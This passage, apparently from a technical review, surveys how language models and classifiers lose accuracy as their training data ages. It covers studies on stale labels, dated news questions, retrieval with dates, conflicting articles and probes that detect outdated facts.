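Accuracy on names and events drops quickly because the name is often the only clue and the old examples don't contain it. For one test tweet about a television series that had just started, models had to decide whether "Priya" meant an Indian actress. All ten models got it wrong in every run with old examples and right in every run with current ones. Accuracy on sentiment lasts longer because a model can interpret a tweet that calls something "very upsetting" without such background.

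A model may recognise a name without knowing what it signals. Pretraining can teach a model who a politician is, but only labelled examples show which party's members now attack that politician. In predicting country hashtags, a model can both fail to recognise names and misjudge what they signal. The accuracy lost by training on old labels in Jin and colleagues' tweet experiments fits the same explanation.

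Larger models lose less accuracy on names with time, probably because they retain more names from pretraining. In Agarwal and Nenkova's tests, newer labels raised BERT's score for names by an average of 3.5 points in its smallest version, 2.2 in the middle one and 1.1 in the largest.

### What studies from 2026 add

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) shows that models that predict review ratings do lose accuracy over time when the measure is fine enough. The study trained models to predict the stars of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, using all reviews up to a given date, and measured the squared error with each star rating weighted equally. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest error at first, down to 0.680, but their error rose by up to 0.128 on later reviews. The error of pretrained models with frozen weights rose less, by 0.043 in the best case,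 but started at 0.806 or higher. The models that declined least were therefore not the most accurate, so the decline alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

Holzinger and Colletti also sorted scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects and found a small loss of about 3 points in AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a paper that belongs to a subject above one that does not. AUC started between 97 and 98, so the share of wrong rankings roughly doubled. The next study found a much larger loss with finer categories.

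*Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) trained classifiers on the oldest documents in three collections and tested them on the newest. The classifiers assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes, legal topics to European Union laws, and research areas from a list of 30 to computer science abstracts. The scores are F1, computed for each document and then averaged.

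| Collection | Old model, old documents | Old model, new documents | New labels, new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, 2008–2010 to 2017–2019 | 55.4 | 47.4 | 62.1 |
| EU laws, 1958–1985 to 2011–2016 | 80.9 | 63.7 | 85.7 |
| Computer science, 1991–2010 to 2021–2025 | 60.6 | 43.4 | 75.0 |

Some classifiers get worse within months, such as the one in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) that predicts which Stack Exchange questions will attract engagement. Without retraining, its AUC fell in 52 weeks from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Retraining after 13, 26 and 39 weeks kept it mostly between 0.65 and 0.70. The classifier predicts readers' behaviour, which can change even if the questions do not.

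The problem of measurement remains with much larger models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated data. Its scores were lower for later years when it predicted which papers a scientific article cites, but higher for later years when it answered news questions. The news questions end in 2020, long before the model's training, so the rise cannot be an effect of its cutoff, and the later questions may simply be easier.

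### Updating a classifier without new labels

Agarwal and Nenkova tested a cheap substitute for human annotation called self-labelling:

1. Fine-tune a model on the old labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the new text.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the old examples and the machine-labelled new ones together.

They compared this with continued pretraining on the new text. Pretraining first and then fine-tuning on the old labels lowered the scores sharply, so they fine-tuned the model on the old labels both before and after pretraining. The table gives the average gain in F1 over a model trained only on the oldest labels.

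| Model and task | New human labels | Continued pretraining | Self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, names in tweets | 1.14 | 0.84 | 2.27 |
| BERT, Amazon reviews | 4.70 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| BERT, newspaper sections | 9.37 | −0.01 | 1.14 |
| RoBERTa, names in tweets | 1.39 | −0.84 | 1.79 |
| RoBERTa, Amazon reviews | 2.49 | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| RoBERTa, newspaper sections | 5.83 | −1.34 | 1.01 |

Self-labelling did better than continued pretraining in every comparison, but the pretraining used only the text of one period's task data. For names, that was 2,000 tweets, whereas Jin and colleagues used 25 million tweets a year. Self-labelling also beat new human labels for names, but it trained on both old and new tweets, while the human-labelled model trained only on new ones. It did not beat human labels for both periods. On newspaper sections, where old labels lowered accuracy most, self-labelling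 gained less than a fifth as much accuracy as new labels did.

Liu and colleagues repeated the method on their three collections and saw almost no improvement. Self-labelling changed the old model's score from 47.4 to 47.0 on hospital notes, from 63.7 to 61.6 on laws and from 43.4 to 43.5 on computer science. This is probably because the old model missed many correct labels. It found only 40 percent of them on the computer science abstracts, and a second model trained on its output would learn to miss the same ones.

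Their own method, KARITA, reuses the old human labels. It selects new documents that the model is unsure of, whose vectors lie far from those of the old documents, or that contain technical terms that were rare in the old collection. For each one, it retrieves the three most similar old documents, replaces some of their terms with synonyms, and trains the model on the edited documents. The synonyms come from specialist thesauri or, except for the hospital notes, from GPT-4o-mini.

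KARITA raised the scores to 60.2, 73.1 and 62.6, closing 87, 43 and 61 percent of the gap to a model with new labels. Without the synonyms, the scores were still 58.9, 70.8 and 62.0, so most of the gain came from further training on the old documents that most resemble the new ones. Old labels therefore hold more usable information than a single round of fine-tuning extracts. But KARITA adapted to the same documents it was tested on, though without their labels, and a live system would first have to collect a batch of new documents. Liu and colleagues also note that KARITA does not handle entirely new concepts or changes in what a label means.

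A team with a limited budget for new labels should usually spend it on recent examples. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to identify the type of weakness behind a software security flaw. Training on examples from only the latest year gave 2.63 points higher accuracy on the following year, on average, than training on the same number sampled from all earlier years. It was more accurate in every year and at every budget they tried.

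## Questions about 2020 news put to stale and updated models

Old pretraining text is often adequate for classification, where names and events seldom decide the label, but less so for question answering, where the answer usually is a name or event. Two DeepMind studies, with many of the same researchers, measured the effect of old text on question answering. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worse a model predicts text written after its training data ends. Liška and colleagues then turned 14 years of news into dated questions and compared several ways of updating a model. Their models are tiny by today's standards, and current models have already trained on news from 2020, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons between kinds of update are still useful.

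### Predicting the text of 2018 and 2019

Raw perplexity is a poor measure of how a model ages, because some months have longer documents that are harder to predict. The team therefore trained two models on each of three collections and compared them on the same test documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. The stale model trained on text up to September 2017. The control trained on the same amount of text, taken backwards from the end of 2019 and excluding the test documents. Both models had 287 million weights.

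| Collection | Control | Stale model | Rise | Share of the control's text from 2018–2019 | Stale model, updating as it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public news crawl, 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 22.17 |
| Larger news collection, 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% | 20.72 |
| Scientific abstracts, 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% | 20.98 |

The scores are perplexities, so lower is better. The gap between the two models widened with each month after the stale model's data ended. The gap also appeared in German news (15.2 percent) and when the whole experiment was repeated with earlier test years.

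The control is hard to match because it trained on other articles from the same months as the test documents and from later months, so its training data may have included other reports of the events it had to predict. No deployed model has that advantage. The three rises are also not comparable, because the control trained on far more text from the test period in one collection than in another.

More recent web text shows a similar pattern. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model of 412 million weights on each year of three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They measured how much higher each model's loss was on a given year's text than the loss of the model trained on that year. This gap grew with the distance between the training year and the year of the text, and it was larger when a model predicted later text than when it predicted earlier text.

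Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a larger stale model, with 448 million weights. Its perplexity was 5.5 percent lower than the smaller stale model's, but its disadvantage grew at a rate that wasn't significantly different. By late 2019, the small control was ahead of the large stale model. The larger model was only 60 percent bigger, so this result alone is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. On *FreshBench*, a benchmark of dated tasks, newer models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about the time after their release, according to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026). Larger versions of BERT lost less performance on names in Agarwal and Nenkova's tests, but a larger model still can't supply a name that was missing from its training text.

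Performance fell most on proper nouns and numbers, and it fell faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. The team picked out 287 words, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern", that were frequent in the test documents and either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The stale model's perplexity was 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. It was 695 on a word's first appearance in a document. On the second appearance, it was 76 if the first was still within the span of text the model could process, and 2,719 if it was not. An old model can therefore handle a new name well if the name appears in the text it is processing, which is the idea behind open-book answering.

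Two small question-answering tests measured the effect of older pretraining text. The first used 438 closed-book questions about who held an office in 2019, such as the governor of Texas. Accuracy fell substantially as the pretraining cutoff moved from 2018 back towards 2012. In the second, the models were given news articles from 2009 and 10,000 questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 of 0.47.

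The last column of the table shows the results of dynamic evaluation, a fix that takes little computation. The model predicts a document, then takes a few training steps on it before moving on to the next. On the two news collections, this closed only about a fifth of the gap to the control. On scientific abstracts, the updating model did better than the control. Perplexity improved far more on the new words than on the average word, falling from 110 to 66 for the new words in the public news crawl. On that collection, updating only the bias terms, 198,000 of the model's weights, worked about as well as updating all of them. But the updated model got worse at predicting text from before 2018, and the older the text, the worse it did.

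### How the dated questions were made

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts every word of a text, but a user who asks a question cares about one fact. For StreamingQA, Liška and colleagues collected about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020, each with its publication date. They made each test question from one article and gave it a date in 2020 on which someone might have asked it.

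A recent question is about an article published in the month before the question date. A past question can be about any article since 2007. One past question, dated 28 April 2020, asks which soft drinks company sponsored the racing driver Mark Webber's team in 2010 (Red Bull). The recent questions are used to measure learning and the past questions to measure forgetting. The test has 20,071 recent and 16,307 past questions, split into four quarters by question date.

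People wrote 8,758 of the questions, and a large language model generated the other 27,620 from an article and a chosen answer. The team kept a generated question only if the model could answer it from the article and the answer appeared in the top ten Google results. The Google filter favours facts that many outlets reported and a search can find, so the generated questions probably make retrieval look better than it would be for real users. The human-written questions did not go through this filter, and the open-book systems scored much lower on them.

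Three annotators had to agree that a question was factual and unambiguous. Each question has three reference answers, and a model's answer receives the highest of its scores against them. In the models' input, each question begins with a sentence such as "Today is Wednesday, May 6, 2020", and each article begins with its publication date.

### Three closed-book models

All three closed-book models have 448 million weights and the same design. They differ in how they took in the news of 2020:

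- **Stale.** It trained for 200,000 steps on articles up to the end of 2019.
- **Updated monthly.** It starts as the stale model and trains for another 10,000 steps on each month's articles, about 100,000 of them, using no older text.
- **Retrained.** It trained from scratch for 200,000 steps on all articles up to the end of 2020.

The team then fine-tuned each model on the same 99,402 questions from 2007 to 2019 to teach it to give short answers. The table shows scores on the generated questions for all of 2020. The monthly model was tested after all twelve of its updates. The last row gives the scores of a person who had read the article.

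| Model | Recent, F1 | Recent, exact match | Past, F1 | Past, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 0.182 | 0.074 | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Updated monthly | 0.229 | 0.110 | 0.149 | 0.057 |
| Retrained | 0.239 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.064 |
| Person with the article | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.781 | 0.603 |

Monthly updates closed 82 percent of the F1 gap between the stale model and the retrained one on recent questions, and 91 percent on the written questions. Even the retrained model rarely gave the right answer. A small model usually can't reproduce a fact that appeared only once or twice in 11 million training articles.

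Each monthly update takes 5 percent as many steps as full training. Twelve updates take 120,000 steps, which is 60 percent of the steps needed to retrain once at the end of the year and 5 percent of those needed to retrain every month.

The monthly model also trained much more on the news of 2020. Those articles make up about 11 percent of the retrained model's data, so the retrained model spent roughly 22,000 steps on them, compared with 120,000 for the monthly model if the batches were the same size. The monthly model still scored slightly lower. Models may therefore learn new facts better when they train on older text at the same time, but the team didn't test this with replay, which mixes older text into the updates.

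Forgetting looks small in F1. Liška and colleagues report that the monthly model fell about 5 percent behind the retrained one, in relative terms, on past questions as its updates moved further beyond the question date. Three quarters after that date, the monthly model scored 0.144 and the retrained one 0.152, a difference smaller than the 0.010 margin of error on each score. On recent questions, the monthly model scored 0.227 in the same quarter as the question and 0.217 three quarters later.

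Exact match shows a clearer loss on past questions than F1, which gives partial credit. The share answered exactly fell from 7.5 percent for the stale model to 5.7 percent after the monthly updates, a drop well outside chance with more than 12,000 questions. But the retrained model also scored lower than the stale one, at 6.4 percent, so about 1.1 points of the 1.8-point drop can't come from training on the months in order. The retrained model had to cover more articles in the same number of steps, which may explain its lower score.

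Larger models have since shown similar gains from newer text. Öncel and colleagues updated six models, and five improved on questions about news from after their original cutoff. The mean gain over all six was 0.043 in macro-F1. Models that had already trained on more text for their size mostly gained less. Five of the six also improved on questions about pages published after the new training text ended, with a mean gain of 0.028, so part of the gain did not come from learning the events themselves.

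### New articles or new weights

An open-book system has an index, a retriever and a generator. The index holds the articles, here cut into six-sentence passages. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and picks the passages that match best. The generator, a language model, reads those passages and writes the answer. Adding the 2020 news enlarged the index from 42.1 to 47.6 million passages and required no training. Liška and colleagues trained the retriever on questions up to 2019 and did not update it afterwards.

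The first of the two systems tested is modelled on retrieval-augmented generation as Lewis and colleagues introduced it in 2020. It uses the closed-book models as generators and processes 20 passages one at a time. The second, Fusion-in-Decoder, uses Google's T5 model and processes 64 passages together. Each monthly update to Fusion-in-Decoder took 4,000 steps.

Most of the improvement came from adding new articles to the index. Fusion-in-Decoder scored an F1 of 0.341 on recent generated questions when the index lacked the newest quarter's articles. Adding them raised the score to 0.565 with the same old generator, and updating the generator monthly raised it to 0.582. For the first system, the new articles added 0.091 to F1 and a retrained generator added another 0.030, but a monthly updated generator added nothing.

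The next table gives F1 with all the articles in the index. In the last two rows, the right article replaces the search results.

| System and generator | Recent, generated | Recent, written | Past, generated | Past, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, old generator | 0.339 | 0.269 | 0.302 | 0.265 |
| First system, updated monthly | 0.338 | 0.268 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
| First system, retrained | 0.369 | 0.289 | 0.312 | 0.270 |
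| Fusion-in-Decoder, old generator | 0.562 | 0.380 | 0.458 | 0.344 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, updated monthly | 0.578 | 0.414 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, retrained | 0.570 | 0.397 | 0.474 | 0.353 |
| Right article, old generator | 0.727 | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.599 |
| Right article, updated monthly | 0.733 | 0.572 | 0.724 | 0.600 |

The last two rows help explain what the new weights do. Updating the generator adds 0.005 on recent generated questions and 0.004 on written ones when it is given the right article, but 0.016 and 0.033 when it has to rely on the search. The update mostly makes up for passages that the search missed. The same reasoning fits the reading test of Lazaridou and colleagues, where a model given the article did no worse for being a year old.

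It is less clear why monthly updates helped one system and not the other. The first system's updates were heavier, at 10,000 steps a month. Its updated generator, like the updated closed-book models, did worse than the old version on past questions. The lighter updates to T5 may have done less damage, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell.

The team always added the new articles to the index, so no test paired an updated generator with an old index. The closed-book scores are the closest substitute, and they suggest that updating the weights alone would have recovered only a small part of what updating the index did.

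### Frequent names and rare names

Models that use search get different questions wrong from models that answer from their weights alone. Liška and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by how often the names in them appear in the news up to 2019. For example, a question about Google's yearly developer conference contains a frequent name, while one asking which actress plays Vanessa Woodfield contains a rare one.

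The closed-book models scored about 10 points of F1 higher on the most frequent names than on the rarest, presumably because those names appeared many more times in their training data. But the chance that the search's first passage was the right one fell by 5 points as names became more frequent. Thousands of articles mention Google and few contain the answer, while almost any article about Vanessa Woodfield is a good candidate. In the open-book systems, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly depended on how frequent the name was.

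The retrained closed-book model beat the stale one by 10 to 15 percent on questions whose answers were frequent in the news of 2020. When a name suddenly becomes common in the news, it also becomes a likely answer, and a model needs recent text to learn this. Updating the weights therefore helps most with the people and events that dominate the year's news, while adding articles helps most with the rest.

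*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from questions about people and things of varying popularity. How well models memorized facts depended closely on the subject's popularity, and larger models were only marginally better on rare subjects. Retrieval helped greatly with rare subjects but sometimes misled strong models on well-known ones they already had right. The paper proposes searching only when the subject is unpopular or the kind of fact is hard to memorize. But after an election changes who holds a famous office, a system that skips the search for popular subjects will keep giving the old name. The paper also notes that its measure of popularity goes out of date.

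Search is still useful for rare facts. *RPDR* (2026), a method for training retrievers on questions about them, cites evidence that even very large models struggle to memorize facts that seldom occur in their training text and tend to confuse them with more popular ones.

### Dates in the search

A question about "the prime minister" matches articles from every year almost equally well, so the search needs some information about dates. Liška and colleagues compared a retriever given the date at the start of each question and article with one that was not. For recent questions, the median gap between the dates of the right article and the retrieved one was 41 days with dates and 1,101 days, about three years, without them. The retriever with dates ranked the right passage in its top 20 for 57 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for the one without.

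The retriever matches dates as words rather than as points in time. For questions from the last quarter of 2020, its results cluster in the right months but show a second, smaller peak exactly one year earlier. It seems to match "November" better than "2020", possibly because its training questions ended in 2019 and so taught it little about what "2020" signals.

Adding dates did not improve results on past questions. These questions have two dates, the date when someone asks and the date in the question itself, and the retriever probably confuses them. The updated Fusion-in-Decoder scored an F1 of 0.711 on past questions with no time expression, 0.469 on those with an absolute one such as "in May 2017", and 0.359 on those with a relative one such as "13 years ago".

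Relative dates are harder, but these three scores make the difference look larger than it is. The questions without a time expression concern events from only a few weeks before the question date, which are easier to find. Relative expressions are also less precise here. For anything more than two years old, the program that added them wrote "N years ago", which covers about a year, while the absolute form names a single month. A fair test would have given both forms the same precision. Some of the resulting questions are also odd English, such as "Which hospital is Jamie Cooper receiving treatment at 13 years ago?"

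Relative dates still cause trouble for newer retrievers. *TEMPS* (2026) notes that a phrase like "earlier this year" in an article has no meaning without the publication date, and that "five years from now" also requires arithmetic. A retriever that compares general meaning neither uses the publication date nor does the arithmetic. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) uses rules to read dates out of questions and passages. It treats a year with no month or day as 15 June of that year and starts with a window of one year on either side. But its rules assign no target date to "last year" or "the predecessor".

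Discarding articles with the wrong date can make retrieval worse. In tests for *TimelyRAG* (2026), filtering strictly by date lowered one retrieval score from 0.209 to 0.168 with keyword search and from 0.178 to 0.139 with vector search. Reordering the results by how well both their content and their dates fit the question did better than plain search. *Re3* (2025) similarly trains a small component to decide how much weight to give recency for each question, since it matters a lot for a question about yesterday's match but not at all for one about a 1990 treaty.

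### When old and new articles disagree

Liška and colleagues did not study facts that conflict because they changed. Their example is the number of seasons of *Game of Thrones*. Articles from different years give different numbers, each correct when published, and an index that only grows contains them all. In a preliminary check, annotators judged only 7 to 11 percent of the questions likely to have a permanent answer. On past generated questions, Fusion-in-Decoder's F1 was 0.494 for these and 0.435 for the rest. The team didn't separate answers that had changed from those that merely could, so the check doesn't show how much of the gap comes from conflicting articles. It also doesn't show whether monthly training replaces an old fact in the weights or adds the new one alongside it. Later tests on revised Wikipedia facts address that question.

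Current systems with web search still have trouble with such conflicts. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, asked 13 models 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model several versions behind the newest, did best, answering 48.6 percent correctly from its weights alone and 70.1 percent with search.

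To find the cause of an error, they first checked whether the search had returned the evidence needed for the answer. They then ran the model again with only the correct documents. If it now answered correctly, they added the other search results back, and if it failed again, they counted the error as distraction by those results. The main weakness of the two best systems was distraction rather than search. These systems often had the right document but followed a conflicting one.

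A second test used fixed sets of documents. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version, got 70.8 percent right with only the correct documents. Adding outdated ones lowered its score by 6.3 points, or nine questions. Mixing in newer pages about a slightly different matter increased the drop to 15.3 points. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, an article from before February 2024 is out of date, while a 2026 page about the most wins by a performer answers a narrower question. Always relying on the newest page would give the wrong answer in the second case.

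Republished old articles and invented ones raised the loss to 27.8 points, and to 36.8 when the team also hid the web addresses. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated documents, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, so the models rely partly on the date on the page. Having a model first drop documents it judged irrelevant or unreliable raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 percent when the set included republished and invented articles. When the only distractors were outdated articles, the same step lowered the score slightly, from 64.6 to 62.5 percent.

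## Released models asked about daily news and changed office-holders

The DeepMind teams trained their own models on older text, so they could compare each one with a model trained on newer text. Outside researchers can't do this with a released model such as GPT-4 or Claude. They can only ask it dated questions and see how its accuracy changes with the date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) tests models this way with Daily Oracle, a set of questions that grows daily with the news.

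### Questions from each day's news

For each day, a program picks six articles from American news outlets, three at random and three from the day's biggest stories. Language models turn them into questions:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini summarizes the article, and the program drops articles that report nothing new.
2. GPT-4 or GPT-4o writes two true-or-false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and two multiple-choice questions.
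3. The same model writes three wrong options for each multiple-choice question.
4. The smaller model gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer was impossible to know before the article appeared. The program keeps questions with at least 13 of the 14 points.

Dai and colleagues tested models on 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. One question was which of four players would go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024 (the answer was Edwin Díaz). Four people checked 60 of the questions, and their pooled judgement matched the program's decision to keep or drop a question in 85 percent of cases. But the four agreed with one another hardly more often than chance on whether a question was unanswerable before publication.

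Eight models answered without any documents. Over the five years, their average accuracy fell from 64.68 to 50.74 percent on true-or-false questions, a drop of 13.9 points, and from 58.30 to 51.69 percent on multiple-choice questions, a drop of 6.6 points. Dai and colleagues report these as relative drops of 21.55 and 11.33 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent on true-or-false questions and 25 percent on multiple-choice questions.

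Part of the fall comes from refusals, which Dai and colleagues count as wrong answers. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B refused roughly 10 to 30 percent of the true-or-false questions and ended up with accuracy below 50 percent. Without these two models, the yearly average on true-or-false questions fell by 14 percent between 2020 and 2024, compared with 18.5 percent for all eight models.

The next table gives multiple-choice accuracy, in percent, for the five models with a known cutoff. The last two columns give its average relative change from one year to the next, before and after the cutoff.

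| Model | Cutoff | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change before | Change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77.67 | 74.32 | 69.37 | 61.84 | −6.26% | −11.78% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.62 | 66.76 | 56.36 | 51.63 | −4.23% | −18.54% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 54.18 | 50.66 | 47.94 | 46.95 | −2.21% | −1.25% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.40 | 44.38 | 41.45 | 43.09 | +0.14% | −0.31% |
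| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 50.71 | 46.81 | 45.20 | 43.28 | −4.46% | −4.07% |

Claude and GPT-4 declined much faster after their cutoffs, but the other three models' rates of decline hardly changed. On true-or-false questions, Claude, Llama and Gemma declined faster after the cutoff, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 declined more slowly. GPT-3.5's average change over all months is −3.08 percent, which no weighted average of its figures in the last two columns, +0.14 and −0.31, can produce. Those columns may leave out the months that compare a date after the cutoff with one before it.

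Dai and colleagues also fitted a trend line to each model's multiple-choice scores and extended it one month at a time. Llama-3-8B's line fell by about 0.06 points a month at its cutoff in March 2023 and by about 0.13 at the end of that year. The lines for GPT-4 and Claude started falling in 2022, more than a year before their cutoffs.

### Recall before the cutoff, forecasts after it

A model whose training data includes May 2024 can answer a question about that month from memory, but a model whose data ends in 2023 has to forecast the answer. Nobody could reliably predict which Mets players would be injured, so accuracy would fall at the cutoff even for a model that knew everything up to that day. Outdated knowledge makes the forecast worse, because a model that has never read about a player's transfer will consider the wrong names. A single accuracy score cannot separate the effect of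 outdated knowledge from the difficulty of forecasting.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives limited evidence of how much a training cutoff matters. From 2022 to 2023, GPT-4 lost 10.4 points on multiple-choice questions and Claude lost 5.0. Claude's training data covered all of 2023, while GPT-4's covered only the first few months. The 5 points that both models lost may be due to harder questions or to less available training text about recent events. The other 5 points that GPT-4 lost look like an effect of its cutoff. On true-or-false questions, however, GPT-4 stayed at 60 percent over the same period while Claude lost 3.7 points, so the evidence is mixed.

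*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces FreshBench, a benchmark of questions from a public forecasting platform. One question asks for President Biden's approval rating on 7 June 2024 and offers ranges two points wide as answers. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.66 on questions from before its release. In the five two-month periods that followed, it scored 0.45, 0.39, 0.36, 0.47 and 0.43. Its accuracy fell about 20 points in the first period and then showed no steady decline, as one would expect if the model had switched from recalling answers to forecasting them.

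Stronger models decline faster on FreshBench partly because they recalled more answers to begin with, so their scores can fall further when recall stops helping. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 0.27 on questions from before its release and still scored 0.24 on questions from the summer of 2024.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which names Daily Oracle as an example, notes that questions written from news articles favour things that happened, because articles seldom report that nothing did. Some are also so specific that "no" is the safe answer for anyone who doesn't know how they were made. Dai and colleagues also tried 12,438 questions from forecasting platforms and found no clear decline over time, which they attribute to poorly written questions and thin coverage before late 2022. Even so, the smooth decline in their main test may depend on how they made its questions.

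A model's stated cutoff may also be the wrong date at which to divide the questions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models to pick the right value for dated American figures, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. They scored a numerical question only if the previous month's value would have been wrong. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. On Daily Oracle, the accuracy of all eight models similarly began to fall faster around September 2021. Dai and colleagues suspect that training collections contain more text from before that date.

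Asking the model what it knows doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76 percent of the scored facts but claimed to know only 38 percent of them. Among facts from the period its training covered, it picked the right value for 75 percent of those it claimed not to know.

### Answering with the article supplied

Supplying current documents is a common remedy for outdated knowledge. Commercial chatbots, which can search the web, averaged 88.1 percent accuracy on questions about breaking news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). In Daily Oracle, the documents had to predate the event, so they could help a model forecast the answer but did not contain it. Dai and colleagues supplied the five best-matching articles, which raised Mixtral's accuracy but lowered Claude's, probably because irrelevant articles interfered with the extensive knowledge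 Claude already had. Even with the articles, every model's accuracy declined over time.

Dai and colleagues also gave the models the article from which each question came. Most then scored around 90 percent, but most still did somewhat worse on later articles. The researchers conclude that the models' internal representations are out of date and that continual pretraining is still necessary. The result doesn't show this, because they had no up-to-date model for comparison and the later questions may have been harder. The small reading test by Lazaridou and colleagues did include an up-to-date model and showed no such loss.

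### Office-holders who changed after the cutoff

Questions about who holds an office don't require forecasting, because a dated record shows which answers have changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote 3,511 questions, each about a single year between 2010 and 2026. A fact has drifted for a model if the recorded answer on the model's cutoff date differs from the answer in April 2026, whether or not the model ever learned the earlier answer.

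The team sorted answers into five categories. The examples and counts below are for Llama-2-7B, with a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Drifted? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Head of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp | 130 |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | 190 |
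| Obsolete current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić | 864 |

A "stale recall" answer names someone who left the post before the model's cutoff. An "obsolete current" answer names the person who held the post on the cutoff date. A "confabulation" matches nobody in the record, though gaps in Wikidata or unusual spellings may explain some of these mismatches.

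The category depends on the model's cutoff as well as its answer. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from then until 2023, and C has coached it since. If a model with a 2022 cutoff is asked in 2026 who the coach is and names B, its answer is "obsolete current". The same answer from a model with a 2024 cutoff is an "anachronism", because C was the coach by then.

The other five models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma-2, with cutoffs from September 2023 to June 2024. On drifted facts, all six gave more confabulated answers than outdated ones, so missing knowledge is a bigger problem than old knowledge for models this small. Llama-2, for example, gave 864 confabulated answers and 355 outdated ones.

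### Recognising an outdated fact from inside the model

While a model answers, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether a fact had drifted. They trained it on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. The measure is again AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

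A question that mentions 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one that mentions 2012, so the year alone is a strong hint. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.98 on questions about all years and 0.80 to 0.93 on questions about years after the cutoff. Methods that look for uncertainty or likely errors averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Models often give outdated answers confidently, so a check for uncertainty misses many of them.

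A model can't have read about a change after its training ended, so the probe must rely on signs that a change was likely. Posts that change hands often are an obvious one. The team compared the probe with a formula that uses only this:

score = 1 − exp(−changes per year before the cutoff × years since the cutoff)

For a team that changes coach every two years, the formula gives a score of 1 − exp(−3/2) = 0.78 three years after the cutoff. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.905 for the probe on the same questions. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond the rate of change, although it isn't clear what.

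The team also asked two models with different cutoffs the same questions. When the office-holder changed between the two cutoffs, the older model received the higher drift score in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons. The team takes this as evidence that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. The largest comparison used 985 questions, more than a quarter of the collection, so it probably included facts the probes had been trained on.

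The probe could help a system decide which answers to check. When only 20 percent of the answers could be looked up, choosing them with the probe caught 63 percent of the outdated ones, compared with 49 percent for the formula and 45 percent for a measure of uncertainty. The probe needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide. The formula needs only the history of the post, so it also works with their models.

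### Old answers from models that have learned the new one

A model can also give an outdated answer even when it has learned the current one. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built TAQA, a set of 20,148 questions based on Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared every model answer with the correct answer for each year. Llama-2-70B had training data up to September 2022, but its answers matched the correct answers for 2019 best. Its training data could include three years of web pages repeating a fact from 2019, but only months of pages repeating one from 2022.

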